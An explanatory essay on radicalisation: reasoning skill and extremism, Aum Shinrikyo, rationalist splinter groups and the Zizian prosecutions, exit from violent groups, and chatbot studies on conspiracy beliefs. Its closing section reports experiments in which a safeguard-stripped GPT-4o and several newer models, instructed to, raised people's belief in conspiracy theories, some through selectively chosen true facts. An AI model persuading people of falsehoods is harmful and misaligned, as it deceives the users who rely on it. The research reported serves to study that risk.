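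The contrast between movements is good evidence that people with different degrees are drawn to different ideologies. The evidence for the mindset is weaker, because it relies on how engineers in general differ from other graduates, and the militants never took a personality test. The need for closure, or a wish for clear answers, also does not seem to predict radicalism by itself. Its correlation with radical attitudes was only 0.03 in the review by Wolfowicz and colleagues, although that figure comes from two samples with 703 people. The need for closure might influence which extreme movement someone joins more than whether they join one.

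If the mindset explanation is right, students choose the degree because of a preference they already had, and the courses may not have changed them. In any case, extremists with engineering degrees have learned to solve difficult problems, so this skill evidently does not make a person immune to extremism.

### Good reasoners and unwelcome numbers

To find out what reasoning skill does, researchers have to measure it directly and vary the conclusion people would like to reach. Dan Kahan, Ellen Peters and colleagues did this in *Motivated Numeracy and Enlightened Self-Government* (2017). They gave 1,111 American adults a test of numeracy, the ability to reason with numbers, and then a problem that most people get wrong. In one version, participants saw results from a skin cream experiment and had to say whether people who used the cream were more likely to get better or worse than people who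 did not.

| | Rash got better | Rash got worse |
|---|---|---|
| Used the cream | 223 | 75 |
| Did not use the cream | 107 | 21 |

The two groups differ in size, so the right comparison is between proportions. Of the patients who used the cream, 223 out of 298 got better, or 75 percent. Of those who did not, 107 out of 128 got better, or 84 percent. The patients who used the cream therefore did worse, although at first glance it seems to work because 223 is the largest number in the table. Other participants saw the same numbers with the column headings swapped, so the cream looked harmful at first glance although the proportions favoured it. More numerate people were better at finding the right answer in both versions.

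Another group saw the same four numbers in a table about cities with and without a ban on carrying concealed handguns in public. The columns showed how many cities had seen crime fall and how many had seen it rise. Depending on the headings, the correct answer was either that crime was more likely to fall in cities with a ban or that it was more likely to rise in them. American liberals generally favour such bans and conservatives generally oppose them, so each answer supported one side's view.

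Participants were more likely to answer correctly when the correct answer suited their politics. The gap was about 25 percentage points among the less numerate and about 45 among the highly numerate. Kahan and colleagues concluded that numerate people use their ability selectively. They accept a first impression that suits them, but if it doesn't, they calculate the proportions and discover that it was wrong. Less numerate people may be just as unhappy with the first impression, but they don't know how to show that it is wrong.

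The wider gap could arise without skill making anyone less accurate. For example, numerate people might give the right answer 80 percent of the time when it suited them and 35 percent when it did not, while less numerate people managed 45 and 20 percent. The gaps would be 45 and 25 points, but the numerate people would be more accurate on both versions. They would also disagree more with their political opponents, because each side would mainly catch the errors that counted against it.

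This famous result has not held up well. Emil Persson and colleagues (2021), in *A preregistered replication of motivated numeracy*, repeated the experiment with a larger sample and an analysis plan fixed in advance, and did not reproduce the wider gap among numerate people. Michael Stagnaro, Ben Tappin and David Rand (2023) also found no association between numerical ability and politically motivated reasoning in a large random sample of Americans. The original difference of about 20 points had a margin of error of about 16, so the true difference could have been much smaller. The later studies deserve more weight. They show that partisan bias is not reliably stronger in people who are good with numbers, but they do not show that partisans reason impartially.

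### Different motives or different prior beliefs

Even the original gap would not have proved that people were reasoning towards the answer they wanted. Liberals and conservatives differ in what they already believe about gun control as well as in what they want to be true, and a person with no stake should be more suspicious of a surprising result than an expected one.

Suppose a woman thinks there is an 80 percent chance that handgun bans reduce crime, and assumes that the study's data reflect the truth. She knows that her first impression of a table like this is right only 60 percent of the time. If the table seems to show that bans work, the probability that her impression is correct is

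(0.80 × 0.60) / (0.80 × 0.60 + 0.20 × 0.40) = 0.86.

If it seems to show that they do not work, the probability is

(0.20 × 0.60) / (0.20 × 0.60 + 0.80 × 0.40) = 0.27.

She has a much better reason to check her arithmetic in the second case, whether or not she would be pleased to find a mistake. A man who thinks there is an 80 percent chance that bans fail should check his in the first case instead. If both are skilled enough to benefit from checking, each will correct the errors that lead to surprising answers and miss the others, as Kahan's partisans seemed to do.

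In *Rethinking the link between cognitive sophistication and politically motivated reasoning* (2021), Tappin, Pennycook and Rand tried to separate political motivation from the influence of prior beliefs by measuring what people already believed about the facts. In three studies, political identity still affected how people judged evidence after the researchers adjusted for those beliefs, which suggests that some motivated reasoning does occur. But this effect was no stronger in better reasoners, whereas the influence of prior beliefs tended to grow with reasoning ability. Statistical adjustment can't remove every difference in belief between the two sides, so even the remaining effect of identity may partly reflect those differences.

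The distinction matters when someone tries to change a believer's mind. If prior beliefs are the cause, a trusted source and good evidence should gradually persuade him. If he does not want to be wrong, more evidence may only give him more to explain away. In both cases he checks unwelcome arguments harder than welcome ones, so someone who starts from a false doctrine can use his reasoning skill to protect it. However, these experiments studied ordinary Americans who spent a few minutes on a problem. Nobody has shown that extremists who reason well keep their beliefs longer.

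### Opinions, joining and leading

The relationship between education and extremism varies. In Western democracies, educated people are very slightly less likely than others to approve of political violence, while among Palestinians in 2001 they were at least as likely to support it. Perhaps education brings people closer to whatever view the politically active part of their society holds, which would explain both results, but no study here tested this. In the Western studies, educated people are on average about as likely as others to join a violent group. Elsewhere, they are overrepresented among militants, which reflects both their own interest in joining and recruiters' preferences.

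Leaders are probably more educated than followers, because they have to write, argue and organize. In a 1983 study cited by Krueger and Malečková, Charles Russell and Bowman Miller examined more than 350 people from 18 groups active between 1966 and 1976, including the Red Brigades in Italy and the Irish Republican Army. About two-thirds of the identified terrorists had at least some university training. This is weak evidence about the rank and file, because Russell and Miller were describing mainly leaders and cadres, the organized core of each group, and relied on newspaper reports, which name prominent members more often than minor ones. Krueger and Malečková compiled their own list of 27 members of the Jewish Underground, which attacked Palestinians in the early 1980s. The list includes teachers, engineers, a chemist and a combat pilot, but Krueger and Malečková did not systematically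 compare these members with other Israelis.

Years of schooling also don't measure what students were taught. Jessica Stern, whose research Krueger and Malečková quote, reported in 2000 that most religious schools in Pakistan taught no mathematics or science, and that many trained their students to fight for extremist movements. A survey that recorded only years of education would score a graduate of such a school the same as someone who had spent those years learning how to test a claim.

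## Extreme groups whose members prized reasoning

Some extremists were well trained in testing claims. In March 1995, members of Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese religious movement, released nerve gas in the Tokyo subway. The people behind the attack included physicists, a chemist and a heart surgeon. Several small high-control groups have formed in the San Francisco Bay Area among people who call themselves rationalists and study how to reason better. Authorities have linked one of those groups to six deaths.

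Two such cases can show that clever people sometimes take a particular route to extremism, but not how often. The cases are famous because they involved clever people and deaths. Nobody has counted the yoga schools and discussion groups whose equally clever members harmed no one. Even in Aum, prosecutors charged fewer than 200 of the roughly 10,000 members in Japan.

### How scientists came to trust Shoko Asahara

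The American psychiatrist Robert Jay Lifton interviewed ten former members of Aum for *Destroying the World to Save It* (1999). None of them had taken part in the killings, so his account of the members who took part relies mostly on confessions, trial testimony and press reports.

Shoko Asahara started the movement in 1984 as a small yoga school in Tokyo. In his books, he promised spiritual powers to anyone who practised, and readers could try the exercises themselves. After enough meditation, fast breathing and missed sleep, many saw lights or felt that they had left their bodies. Kenichi Hirose, a physics graduate who later released gas on one of the trains, recalled that soon after he began reading the books, he felt energy surge up his spine as Asahara had described.

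Lifton thinks such experiences were central to Asahara's hold on his followers. A scientist could easily have regarded them as a successful experiment, since what Asahara predicted had happened. His followers went on to believe that he could see people's past lives and foretell the future, but the result showed only that the exercises produce strange sensations. A physician would have known that sleeplessness and overbreathing can cause such sensations in people of any religion. To test Asahara's own powers, recruits would have had to do the same exercises with another teacher, or with none, and compare the results.

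### From training to killing

Aum raised its demands in steps. Lay members paid for courses and then for more expensive initiations. More than a thousand became renunciates, who gave Aum their property, broke off contact with their families and lived in its communes on little food and sleep. They learned to treat an order that seemed senseless or wrong as a test set by the guru. They also learned to treat doubt as an impurity to remove through more practice, so they could have many doubts without counting any as evidence against the guru.

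Aum's killings began after a follower died accidentally during harsh training in 1988. The group was hoping to gain legal recognition as a religion, and its leaders secretly burned the body. Early the next year they had a member killed who knew about the death and wanted to leave. In November 1989, senior members murdered Tsutsumi Sakamoto, a lawyer who represented followers' families, along with his wife and baby son.

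Asahara justified killing with his own version of *poa*, a Tibetan Buddhist practice meant to help a dying person's consciousness towards a better rebirth. He taught that a person who keeps doing evil builds up bad karma and will suffer terribly for it after death, and that a guru who can see this karma may therefore have the person killed, as a kindness, and send his consciousness somewhere better. As with al-Muhajiroun's lessons on salvation, the conclusion follows if one accepts the teacher's authority, and nobody could check what happened to the victim's consciousness after death.

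Asahara had spoken of killing on a guru's orders as early as 1987, before anyone died, so he did not invent the idea to excuse the first death. But Ian Reader, a scholar of Japanese religion, stresses that accidental death and its concealment in *Religious Violence in Contemporary Japan* (2000), and the choice of targets supports him. The early victims could have exposed the movement. In 1994 members released gas near the homes of judges hearing a land dispute against Aum, and they attacked the subway when the leaders expected police raids. The leaders had to commit further crimes to keep the first death hidden. The doctrine probably mattered most to followers who had nothing to hide at first and needed a reason to obey. Ikuo Hayashi, the heart surgeon, told the court that he went ahead despite wavering when he saw the passengers he was about to kill.

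The inner circle could have noticed the same pattern. If Asahara had picked out people by their karma, his victims should have been evildoers from all over Japan, and few of them should have been his own critics. Ordinary members did not know about the murders, but they saw him fail publicly in 1990, when he and 24 followers stood for parliament and all lost. He blamed a rigged count. The simpler explanation was that he could not foresee the future, which also gave members reason to doubt that he knew what awaited people after death.

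### Small groups around the Bay Area rationalists

The rationalist community formed around the Sequences, Eliezer Yudkowsky's essays on how to think better. Ozy Brennan's *Why Are There So Many Rationalist Cults?* (2025) describes perhaps half a dozen small groups within the community that adopted very strange beliefs. Brennan belongs to the community and interviewed ten people connected with these groups, including the father of Brennan's child's best friend. These ties probably made people more candid, but they may also have affected whom Brennan reached and believed. Brennan considers the community as a whole remarkably functional and says that Yudkowsky has shown little interest in leading a cult.

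Leverage Research, an independent research organization, tried to build a complete theory of psychology. One of its techniques was "belief reporting", in which a person resolved to tell the truth and then said what he believed. Someone might report that he did not love his partner and end the relationship, when perhaps he had only been irritated that day. Even if he was sincere and looked inward carefully, the technique gave him no way to tell a passing mood from a settled belief.

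Some researchers came to think that mental processes could pass from one mind to another, and they called these processes "demons". The term started as a metaphor, but over time many came to believe in the occult. People then had to plan around their colleagues' belief in demons even when deciding who would buy the groceries. A newcomer could easily have mistaken the effects of this belief for the effects of demons.

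Leverage seems to have become isolated without anyone planning it. The researchers lived together to save money and mostly made friends and dated within the organization, which also provided meals, transport and help in a mental health crisis. Anyone who left lost all of this at once. The research groups also kept their work secret from each other, so the groups that functioned well could not correct the others.

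Brent Dill, who led the Black Lotus camp at the Burning Man festival, controlled what its members heard. If a member objected to his behaviour, he asked several others for their opinion. Three might tell him that he was in the wrong, and he would send the fourth, who sided with him, to talk to the objector. If each follower has a 25 percent chance of siding with him and he asks four independently, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.75⁴, or about 68 percent. The objector hears an apparently ordinary member defend Dill and doesn't know that he selected that member, though she could have found out by asking the others herself.

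Many members of such groups were unemployed, mentally ill or cut off from their families, but Brennan describes a man who was also vulnerable and held grand beliefs, yet avoided a bad outcome. Mike Blume was depressed, lonely and out of work when he joined a rationalist group house called Benton House, and he believed that the future of the universe depended on his getting out of bed. He learned to program there, recovered, and now works as a programmer and gives to charity.

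Brennan thinks the difference came from how people spent their days. Groups that wrote software or built things got regular evidence of whether they were succeeding, while the worst groups spent up to ten hours at a time discussing their members' psychology. Even within Leverage, a group that worked on a cryptocurrency was healthier than those that held the long sessions. Practical work may keep a group sane, but people who get on well may also be better at practical work, and interviews with ten people cannot distinguish between these explanations.

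### The charges against the Zizians

The Zizians, as outsiders call them, are a loose group around Jack LaSota, known as Ziz, a transgender woman whom authorities describe as its apparent leader. Associated Press' *Judge allows members of Zizians group to work together on defense* (2026) describes the members as young computer scientists with radical beliefs about veganism, gender identity and AI. One member died in 2022 during an attack on a California landlord, Curtis Lind. On New Year's Eve that year, Michelle Zajko's parents were shot dead in Pennsylvania. Lind was killed in January 2025, and three days later a shootout at a traffic stop in Vermont killed the border agent David Maland and a member of the group, Felix Bauckholt.

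In early 2026, The Independent's *A year after border agent's killing, 7 Zizians fight criminal charges* reported that seven members were in jail in three states and that none had yet stood trial.

| Defendant | Main charges | Position in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Jack LaSota | Possessing guns as a fugitive (federal court, Maryland) | Pleads not guilty; in custody in November |
| Michelle Zajko | Murder of her parents (Pennsylvania); lying to a gun dealer (Vermont) | Murder charge in June; says she is innocent |
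| Daniel Blank | Trespassing, weapons and drugs (Maryland) | Case suspended; free |
| Teresa Youngblut | Murder of Maland (federal court, Vermont) | Pleads not guilty; could face the death penalty |
| Maximilian Snyder | Murder of Lind (California) | Awaiting trial early in the year |
| Two others | The 2022 attack on Lind (California) | Awaiting trial early in the year |

The evidence is still in dispute. The district attorney who charged Zajko said "we don't have a smoking gun" and described a case built from many small pieces (WHYY, *Delco DA charges woman allegedly tied to extremist Zizian group with murder*). Youngblut's lawyers question the police account of the shooting (Keays, 2026, *‘Substantial concerns’*). At a hearing in September, the judge complained that evidence was being shared too slowly and set the next hearing for November 23 (Keays, 2026, *‘If you can’t do it, I’ll do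 it’*).

Fenton (2026) reports in *Alleged Zizian cult leader will represent self in Maryland federal prosecution* that LaSota will represent herself in her federal case. Two articles by Andy Ngo, both openly hostile to her, add details. *Zizian trans cult leader Jack LaSota to represent himself* reports that prosecutors have not charged her over any of the deaths and that her Maryland state case stopped in August. *Judge denies trans death cult leader’s release* reports that on November 24 a federal judge refused to free her before trial, calling her a flight risk and a danger.

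### Whether a theory of rational choice led to violence

Brennan argues that the Zizians turned violent because they believed an obscure version of decision theory (the study of rational choice) under which a person should always escalate when threatened. The idea has some logic, since people who expect you to fight back whatever the consequences have no reason to threaten you. If everyone knows your policy, you may never have to carry it out.

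But the policy deters only people who know about it and believe it. A landlord who wants his rent or a police officer who stops a car has probably never heard of the theory, so someone who follows the policy ends up fighting people it did not deter. A member could have noticed this by asking whether the people she dealt with were like the ones in the theory, even if she found no fault in the mathematics.

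Brennan has two reasons to blame the belief. The Zizians argued for their decision theory for years before any violence, and Snyder seems to have had little contact with LaSota beyond reading her blog. If a court convicts him, his would be an unusual case of someone killing because of what he had read, without much contact with its author. But news reports in 2025 said that he and Youngblut had applied for a marriage licence, so a personal bond may have mattered too.

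Brennan admits that anything said about the group's inner workings is speculative, because it has no former members to interview. People who joined tended to disappear from the internet for months. PhillyVoice's *Woman with ties to Zizians, a cultlike extremist group, charged* (2026) reports that, according to prosecutors, Zajko became estranged from her parents in 2022, the year she became involved with the group. Members' isolation may have made the theory more convincing, or it may have resulted from their belief in the theory.

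The members' sense of importance probably also played a part. Many rationalists expect AI to cause human extinction unless someone prevents it, and most respond by looking for a job that might help. An interviewee who knew the Zizians told Brennan that "it's a story in which they matter". Significance quest theory would predict that such a story appeals to people.

Rationalists admire people who take ideas seriously, meaning that they work out what a belief implies and act on it. Brennan wants to keep this habit, but advises rationalists to trust a conclusion less the longer and more abstract the reasoning behind it, especially if the conclusion permits harming someone. If an argument has ten steps and each has an independent 90 percent chance of being right, the chance that all ten are right is about 35 percent. A person who checks the steps one at a time may find each convincing and not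 notice that at least one is probably wrong.

### Refusing an argument one cannot refute

The psychiatrist Scott Alexander, whose blog many rationalists read, goes further in *Epistemic Learned Helplessness* (2013, later reposted on Slate Star Codex). When he was young he read Immanuel Velikovsky, who rewrote ancient history around cosmic catastrophes, and found him obviously right. Then he read the rebuttals, and then the replies to the rebuttals, and each seemed obviously right in turn. Reading other cranks finally helped him. Each seemed to have proved his theory, but the theories contradicted each other, so most of the proofs had to be wrong. Alexander concluded that he could not judge arguments in this field, and decided to believe the professors and ignore any clever argument against them.

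He defends this as correct Bayesian reasoning. Suppose a strange theory has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being true, and a true theory would come with a convincing argument 90 percent of the time. If an expert finds arguments for false theories convincing only 1 percent of the time, hearing a convincing argument should raise her estimate to about 8 percent. If an amateur finds them convincing 60 percent of the time, it should raise his to only about 0.15 percent. If he found arguments for true and false theories convincing equally often, his estimate should not change at all.

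Alexander suggests this may help explain why so many militants were engineers. A clever engineer may never have met anyone who could argue him into nonsense, so he has not learned to distrust a convincing argument, even one for terrorism. His explanation is a guess, and Aum's scientists fit it only partly, since they were often persuaded by an experience rather than an argument. It fits Brennan's account of the Zizians better.

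Alexander concedes that people who refuse strange arguments will never discover that something everyone believes is false. Brennan similarly notes that the rationalists were right about masks early in the COVID-19 pandemic, when many others were wrong. What sounds strange also depends on where a person lives. A renunciate in one of Aum's communes who rejected every argument that sounded odd would have rejected the arguments against Asahara. Respectable opinion can also be cruel. In 1927 the US Supreme Court upheld compulsory sterilization, with only one justice dissenting.

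A narrower rule avoids much of this drawback. Brennan suggests that rationalists consider "ethical injunctions", a short list of acts such as murder that a person refuses to commit however good the argument for them seems. Someone who follows this rule can still believe strange things, publish them and find out that he is wrong. It would have stopped Hayashi on the train even if he could find no flaw in Asahara's doctrine. It would also have stopped John Brown in 1856, though he could still have spoken against slavery and helped people escape from it.

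## How people leave, and what changes their minds

A militant can stop fighting because he is tired, in prison or expecting a child, without deciding that he was wrong to fight. Disengagement means stopping extremist activity, whether or not beliefs change. Deradicalization means giving up the beliefs that justified the activity. Deconversion means losing a faith or ideology together with the identity built on it.

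Any of these can happen alone, because a person's conduct, opinions about violence and sense of identity depend on different things. Some of al-Muhajiroun's activists left when the risk of prison grew, though that gave them no reason to think the doctrine false. Someone who no longer believes may stay because he is afraid of his comrades or has nowhere else to live. A devout man can stop believing that his religion requires violence and remain devout. Devon Arthurs, the neo-Nazi who converted to Islam and killed his roommates, lost one ideology and the identity attached to it without becoming any less violent.

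Speckhard (2020), a psychologist who studies terrorism, notes that disengagement does not require deradicalization and may not lead to it. She still wants governments to try to change the beliefs of terrorism suspects and prisoners, because groups like ISIS and al-Qaeda pose an ideological challenge.

### Exit as a test of the explanations

What loosens a commitment is a clue to what held it, so each explanation of why people join also suggests when they should leave:

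- If a need for significance holds someone, he should leave when the group makes him feel small or when something else makes him feel that he matters.
- If friendships hold him, he should leave after quarrels inside the group or new attachments outside it.
- If the ideas hold him, he should leave when he stops believing them.
- If past sacrifices hold him, he should find it harder to leave the more he has given up.
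- If distorted evidence holds him, better information should help.
- If rigid thinking holds people, the most flexible members should leave first.

People's reasons for leaving are an imperfect clue to why they joined. A recruit who joined for the ideas may leave because he can't stand his commander. People who have left also explain themselves in hindsight, just as converts do.

### Why members of violent groups leave

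The psychologist John Horgan interviewed former members of groups including al-Qaeda, the IRA and the UVF, a loyalist paramilitary group in Northern Ireland. He repeatedly heard that life in the movement had not matched the romantic picture they once had of it. Someone who joined to become a bomber might spend his days as a lookout. This fits significance quest theory, since a lookout gets little of the glory he came for.

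But these interviews, like studies that look only at attackers, lack a comparison group, and the people who stayed may have been just as disappointed.

In *Why they leave*, Altier, Boyle and colleagues (2017) tried to measure how common each reason for leaving was, using 87 autobiographical accounts by people who had been involved in terrorism. They distinguished push factors, which drive members out, from pull factors, such as a job or a family, which attract them elsewhere. Push factors were more common. According to Peace Science Digest's *Reasons for Leaving Terrorist Organizations*, the most prominent were disillusionment with the group's strategy or actions, its leaders, other members and day-to-day work. Burnout also played some part. Altier and colleagues found that such disappointments drove more departures than loss of faith in the ideology did.

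Few militants publish their life stories, so these writers were not typical. Although they would presumably have liked to describe a moral awakening, they often described disappointment with how the group worked. However, someone who blames his leaders doesn't have to admit that he was wrong himself.

These results fit the theories about needs and friendships better than the theory that people stay because of their beliefs. However, disillusionment with strategy is also a change of mind. Someone who expected a bombing campaign to win independence within a few years, and sees after ten that it hasn't, has learned from events, as Dorothy Martin's followers could have when no saucer came. He may still have the same goal, but he has given up a belief about what violence achieves, and that is often enough to make him stop.

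More recent research suggests that ideas also play some part in why people leave. *Pathways Out of Violent Extremism* (2026) lists a shift in ideology and morality as a push factor, alongside personal risks, conflict within the group and damage to relationships. It lists humanizing experiences with members of other groups, support from other people, and new priorities as pull factors. Peace Science Digest's *Push and Pull Factors in Disengagement from Islamic Extremist Organizations* reports that Michael Kenney and Julie Chernov Hwang, who studied British and Indonesian Islamists, found no single factor that explained leaving.

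Deconversion also usually involves more than doubt. Heinz Streib, a German scholar of religion, and his colleagues interviewed about 100 people in Germany and the United States who had left religious groups. They reported in 2009 that deconversion can involve the loss of religious experience, intellectual doubt, moral criticism, emotional suffering and a break with the community. On questionnaires, deconverts scored as more open to new experiences and less fundamentalist than members who had stayed, as the rigidity view would predict. But the deconverts answered after leaving, and leaving may itself make a person more open.

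### The Tamil Tigers

The Tamil Tigers fought for decades for a separate state in Sri Lanka and were notorious for suicide bombings. After the army defeated them in May 2009, the government took in about 12,000 members for rehabilitation. Hettiarachchi's *Rehabilitation to deradicalise detainees* describes a programme with six components for the detainees and a seventh for the communities they would return to. Activities ranged from job training to yoga.

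In *Deradicalizing Detained Terrorists* (2017), Webber, Chernikova and colleagues used this programme to test significance quest theory, which implies that giving people another way to matter should reduce their support for violence. Arie Kruglanski, who developed the theory, and Malkanthi Hettiarachchi were on the team.

Pacific Standard's *Deradicalizing Terrorists Can Work* describes a study comparing 490 former Tigers who went through the full programme with 111 who had access only to a minimal version. At the beginning and end of a year, the detainees answered five questions about their support for violent extremism and eleven about shame, humiliation and insignificance. Support for extremism fell further in the full programme than in the minimal one. In a second study, former detainees expressed less extremism after their release than comparable people in the community.

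Nobody assigned the detainees to the two versions at random, so the groups may have differed from the start. If officials gave the minimal version to the people they thought hardest to reform, for example, those people might have changed less in any programme. The Tigers' defeat is unlikely to explain the difference between the groups, because both had lost the same war, but it may explain much of the overall fall.

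The answers are also doubtful. All the detainees had a reason to seem reformed, and those in the full programme had spent a year learning what the government wanted to hear. Sangam's *Confronting the Truth about Sri Lanka’s Post-war ‘Rehabilitation’ Program*, a critical article on a Tamil association's website, points out that the researchers counted greater goodwill towards the Sri Lankan government as evidence of success. Prisoners had reason to express that goodwill to visitors whether or not they felt it. The second study has a similar weakness, because former detainees probably have more to fear from a wrong answer than neighbours who were never detained.

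Even if the full programme did reduce extremism, the study cannot show that a restored sense of significance was the reason. Detainees who learned a trade could also look forward to an income, and a packed timetable may have left them less time with their old comrades. The results fit several rival theories almost as well as they fit significance quest theory.

### Reoffending and the evidence on exit programmes

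Reoffending is a more objective measure than a questionnaire, but it is too rare to show much about whether a programme works. Thomas Renard (2020) examined 557 convicted jihadists in Belgium and found that fewer than 5 percent had returned to terrorist activity. A programme that changed no one could therefore still report that 95 percent of its graduates had stayed out of terrorism.

Suppose that 5 percent of released prisoners would reoffend without help, and a programme halves this to 2.5 percent. Researchers would need about 900 people in the programme and 900 outside it to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference. Renard's entire sample was smaller than either group. Low reoffending rates also have other possible causes, such as age, police surveillance and the collapse of the group a prisoner might have rejoined. Some people also reoffend without getting caught.

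Horgan and Braddock (2010), in *Rehabilitating the Terrorists*, found no consensus on what counts as success in reforming a terrorist. A man who keeps his radical opinions but lives peacefully is a success for a programme that aims at disengagement and a failure for one that aims at deradicalization.

The evidence had not improved much a decade later. A review of research on prisons by XCEPT (2022), a research programme on conflict, concluded that researchers understand relatively little about why imprisonment makes some terrorists violent and others peaceful. In 2024 James Lewis, Sarah Marsden and others reviewed schemes that give each participant an individual support plan. They found a good deal of research on how to run them but hardly any on whether they work. *Reintegrating Terrorists in the Netherlands* is fairly typical of the existing research. It draws on 72 interviews with staff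 of the Dutch probation service and several of their clients, and concludes that the service's approach rests on a sound understanding of how people leave. That is a reason to think the approach is sensible, but interviews cannot show how many clients would have reoffended without it.

### Whether argument changes minds

Exit programmes combine conversation with jobs, family contact and the passage of time, so their results don't show the effect of argument alone. Chatbot experiments can isolate that effect, although the beliefs involved are much less dangerous.

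*Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2024) reports the best-known experiments. American participants described a conspiracy theory they believed and the evidence that had convinced them. A chatbot summarized the theory in a sentence, and participants rated their confidence in it from 0 to 100. Some then talked with the chatbot for an average of eight minutes while it responded to their specific evidence and argued against the theory. Others chatted about something unrelated, such as whether they preferred cats or dogs.

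Belief fell by 16.8 points more among people who had argued with the chatbot than among the others, and by 12.3 points more in a repeat of the experiment. In the first experiment, 27 percent of those who had argued with the chatbot ended below the midpoint of the scale, compared with 2 percent of the others. The effect was still there two months later.

The researchers also express these effects as 1.15 and 0.79 standard deviations, far above the average of 0.16 for earlier attempts to reduce conspiracy beliefs. That comparison overstates the chatbot's advantage because the researchers left out anyone who had rated the theory below 50. This limited the initial ratings to half the scale and reduced their spread, so the same fall in points equals more standard deviations.

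The journal *Science* later attached a warning to the paper. Phelan reports in *Editorial Expression of Concern on 2024 Research Article* that the researchers had applied their screening rules inconsistently and that a coding error had added stray rows to the public data. The researchers told the journal that the corrected results matched the originals in direction, statistical significance and size, and *Science* began checking this itself. In Retraction Watch's *Science flags paper that found AI chatbots help debunk conspiracy theories*, the political scientist Brendan Nyhan says that he and his students reproduced the results in two independent experiments.

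The original team has also repeated the work with 2,193 new participants, so the central finding no longer depends on the disputed data. In *Just the Facts*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2026) changed one feature of the conversation at a time to find out which features mattered.

| Experiment | Version of the conversation | Average fall in belief (points) |
|---|---|---|
| First | Standard dialogue | 10.9 |
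| First | Chatbot told to inform, not persuade | 11.6 |
| First | Replies about half as long | 13.8 |
| First | Participants warned that it would try to change their minds | 9.1 |
| First | Exchange presented as a debate | 11.9 |
| First | Chatbot told to persuade without evidence or reasoning | 3.8 |
| Second | Standard dialogue | 14.6 |
| Second | One tailored message and no dialogue | 11.8 |
| Second | Dialogue about an unrelated topic | 1.4 |

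Only removing evidence and reasoning clearly weakened the effect. Without them, the chatbot still told people that their theory was false, but it relied on stories, analogies and appeals to sympathy for the people affected. The first experiment could reliably detect only differences of about 6 or 7 points, so it may have missed smaller influences. Whether people know they are talking to a machine also makes little difference. PsyPost's *AI conversations can reduce belief in conspiracies* reports similar effects when participants believed they were talking to a human expert.

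Methods other than supplying facts may also work. In *Using an AI-powered “street epistemologist” chatbot and reflection tasks*, the chatbot prompted believers to reflect on the uncertainties in their theory, and their conviction weakened afterwards.

Costello and colleagues think their results count against theories in which people hold such beliefs to satisfy psychological needs, since someone who needs a belief should not give it up after eight minutes of facts. The psychologist Robbie Sutton disagrees. In Science News' *Talking to a chatbot may weaken someone’s belief in conspiracy theories*, he compares a conspiracy theory to junk food that leaves people hungry, and correctly notes that most participants still believed theirs. Even in the 2026 experiment with the larger effect, average belief fell only from 80.5 to 65.9. Evidence clearly weakens these beliefs somewhat, but a psychological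 need could still sustain the belief that remains.

### Believers with more to lose

The effect seems to be smaller in people who care more about the belief. In the 2024 experiments, belief fell by about 6 points among participants who called their theory extremely important to their worldview. In 2026, it fell by 9.8 points among people who considered the theory very important and 14.7 among the rest, although that difference could be due to chance. Among people whose friends and relatives mostly shared the belief, it still fell by 7.3 points.

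In a further analysis of the 2024 data, Costello and colleagues found that belief fell by 12.2 points even among people well below average in their willingness to revise beliefs in light of evidence. Belief fell further among more open-minded people, but the researchers measured open-mindedness about twelve days after the conversation, and people who had changed their minds may have rated themselves as more open-minded as a result.

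Antisemitic conspiracy theories are a harder test because they are tied to hostility towards a group. In *Short Dialogues with AI Reduce Belief in Antisemitic Conspiracy Theories*, Rabb, Levontin and colleagues studied 1,224 Americans who believed at least one such theory, for example that powerful Jewish families manipulate world events. Conversations with a chatbot reduced belief by 13.1 points compared with an unrelated conversation. Only telling people that they believed a dangerous conspiracy theory reduced belief much less. Participants who began with unfavourable views of Jews also became about 7 points more favourable towards them. The effect on belief was weaker among the quarter of participants who believed antisemitic theories most strongly.

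About a month later, roughly four-fifths of the fall in belief remained among people who had argued with the chatbot. Their average belief was 82.3 before the conversation, 67.4 straight after it and 70.3 at the follow-up. The researchers estimated that 49 percent of the immediate change remained, but they were measuring the gap between the groups, which had narrowed mainly because belief had also drifted down among people who hadn't argued with the chatbot.

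Chatbots can also reduce conspiracy beliefs when there is little established evidence. *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models* (2026) tested them on theories about events that had just happened. According to New Atlas' *Purpose-built chatbot debunks conspiracy theories*, the 1,514 participants held conspiracy beliefs about the 2024 attempt to assassinate Donald Trump or the 2025 killing of the activist Charlie Kirk, and the chatbot reduced those beliefs. It told participants when there was not enough information to draw a conclusion.

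None of these people had built a life around the belief. Costello and colleagues acknowledge that they have not tested active members of conspiracy groups, and their conversations did not significantly reduce people's willingness to join a protest, which was low to begin with. A survey participant who changes his mind at his computer still has his job, his friends and his home. Charles Laughead, who had lost his job over the flying-saucer prophecy, had much more to lose by admitting a mistake. The experiments show that firm believers can respond to evidence when they have almost nothing to lose by changing their minds, and a committed militant is rarely in that position.

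### Using the same method to implant false beliefs

If chatbots change minds by supplying what look like relevant facts, false claims should work too. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) tested this in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*. Each of 3,996 Americans named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, and a chatbot then argued either for or against it.

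In the first experiment, a version of OpenAI's GPT-4o whose safeguards the researchers had removed raised belief in a conspiracy theory by 13.6 points when it argued for the theory and lowered belief by 12.1 when it argued against it, a difference that was not statistically significant. The ordinary version of GPT-4o was about as effective in both directions. In the first experiment, participants who heard the case for the conspiracy rated the arguments somewhat stronger than did those who heard the case against it, and the two groups rated their chatbots as equally unbiased.

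Instructing the chatbot to use only accurate information cut how much it raised belief in conspiracies by about two-thirds, to 4.6 points, and left its ability to debunk them almost unchanged. The increase in belief shrank partly because the chatbot sometimes ended up arguing against the theory it was supposed to promote. But a chatbot can still mislead with accurate claims by picking out suspicious facts and omitting their context, much like the simulated one that misled users by choosing which truths to report. In the first experiment, the quarter of pro-conspiracy conversations with the most accurate claims still raised belief by 10.7 points.

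Newer models differed widely. When told to promote a conspiracy theory, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok 4 raised belief by 16 to 23 points. GPT-5.2 usually argued against the theory despite its instructions, and belief fell by 14 points.

Arguing for the truth did work better in some ways. In the first experiment, 16 percent of the people who heard arguments against a theory moved by at least 40 points, compared with 7 percent of those who heard arguments for it. In the last experiment, participants also wrote a social media post before and after the conversation. Debunking made them much less willing to share posts that supported the theory, while promoting the theory had little effect on what they would share.

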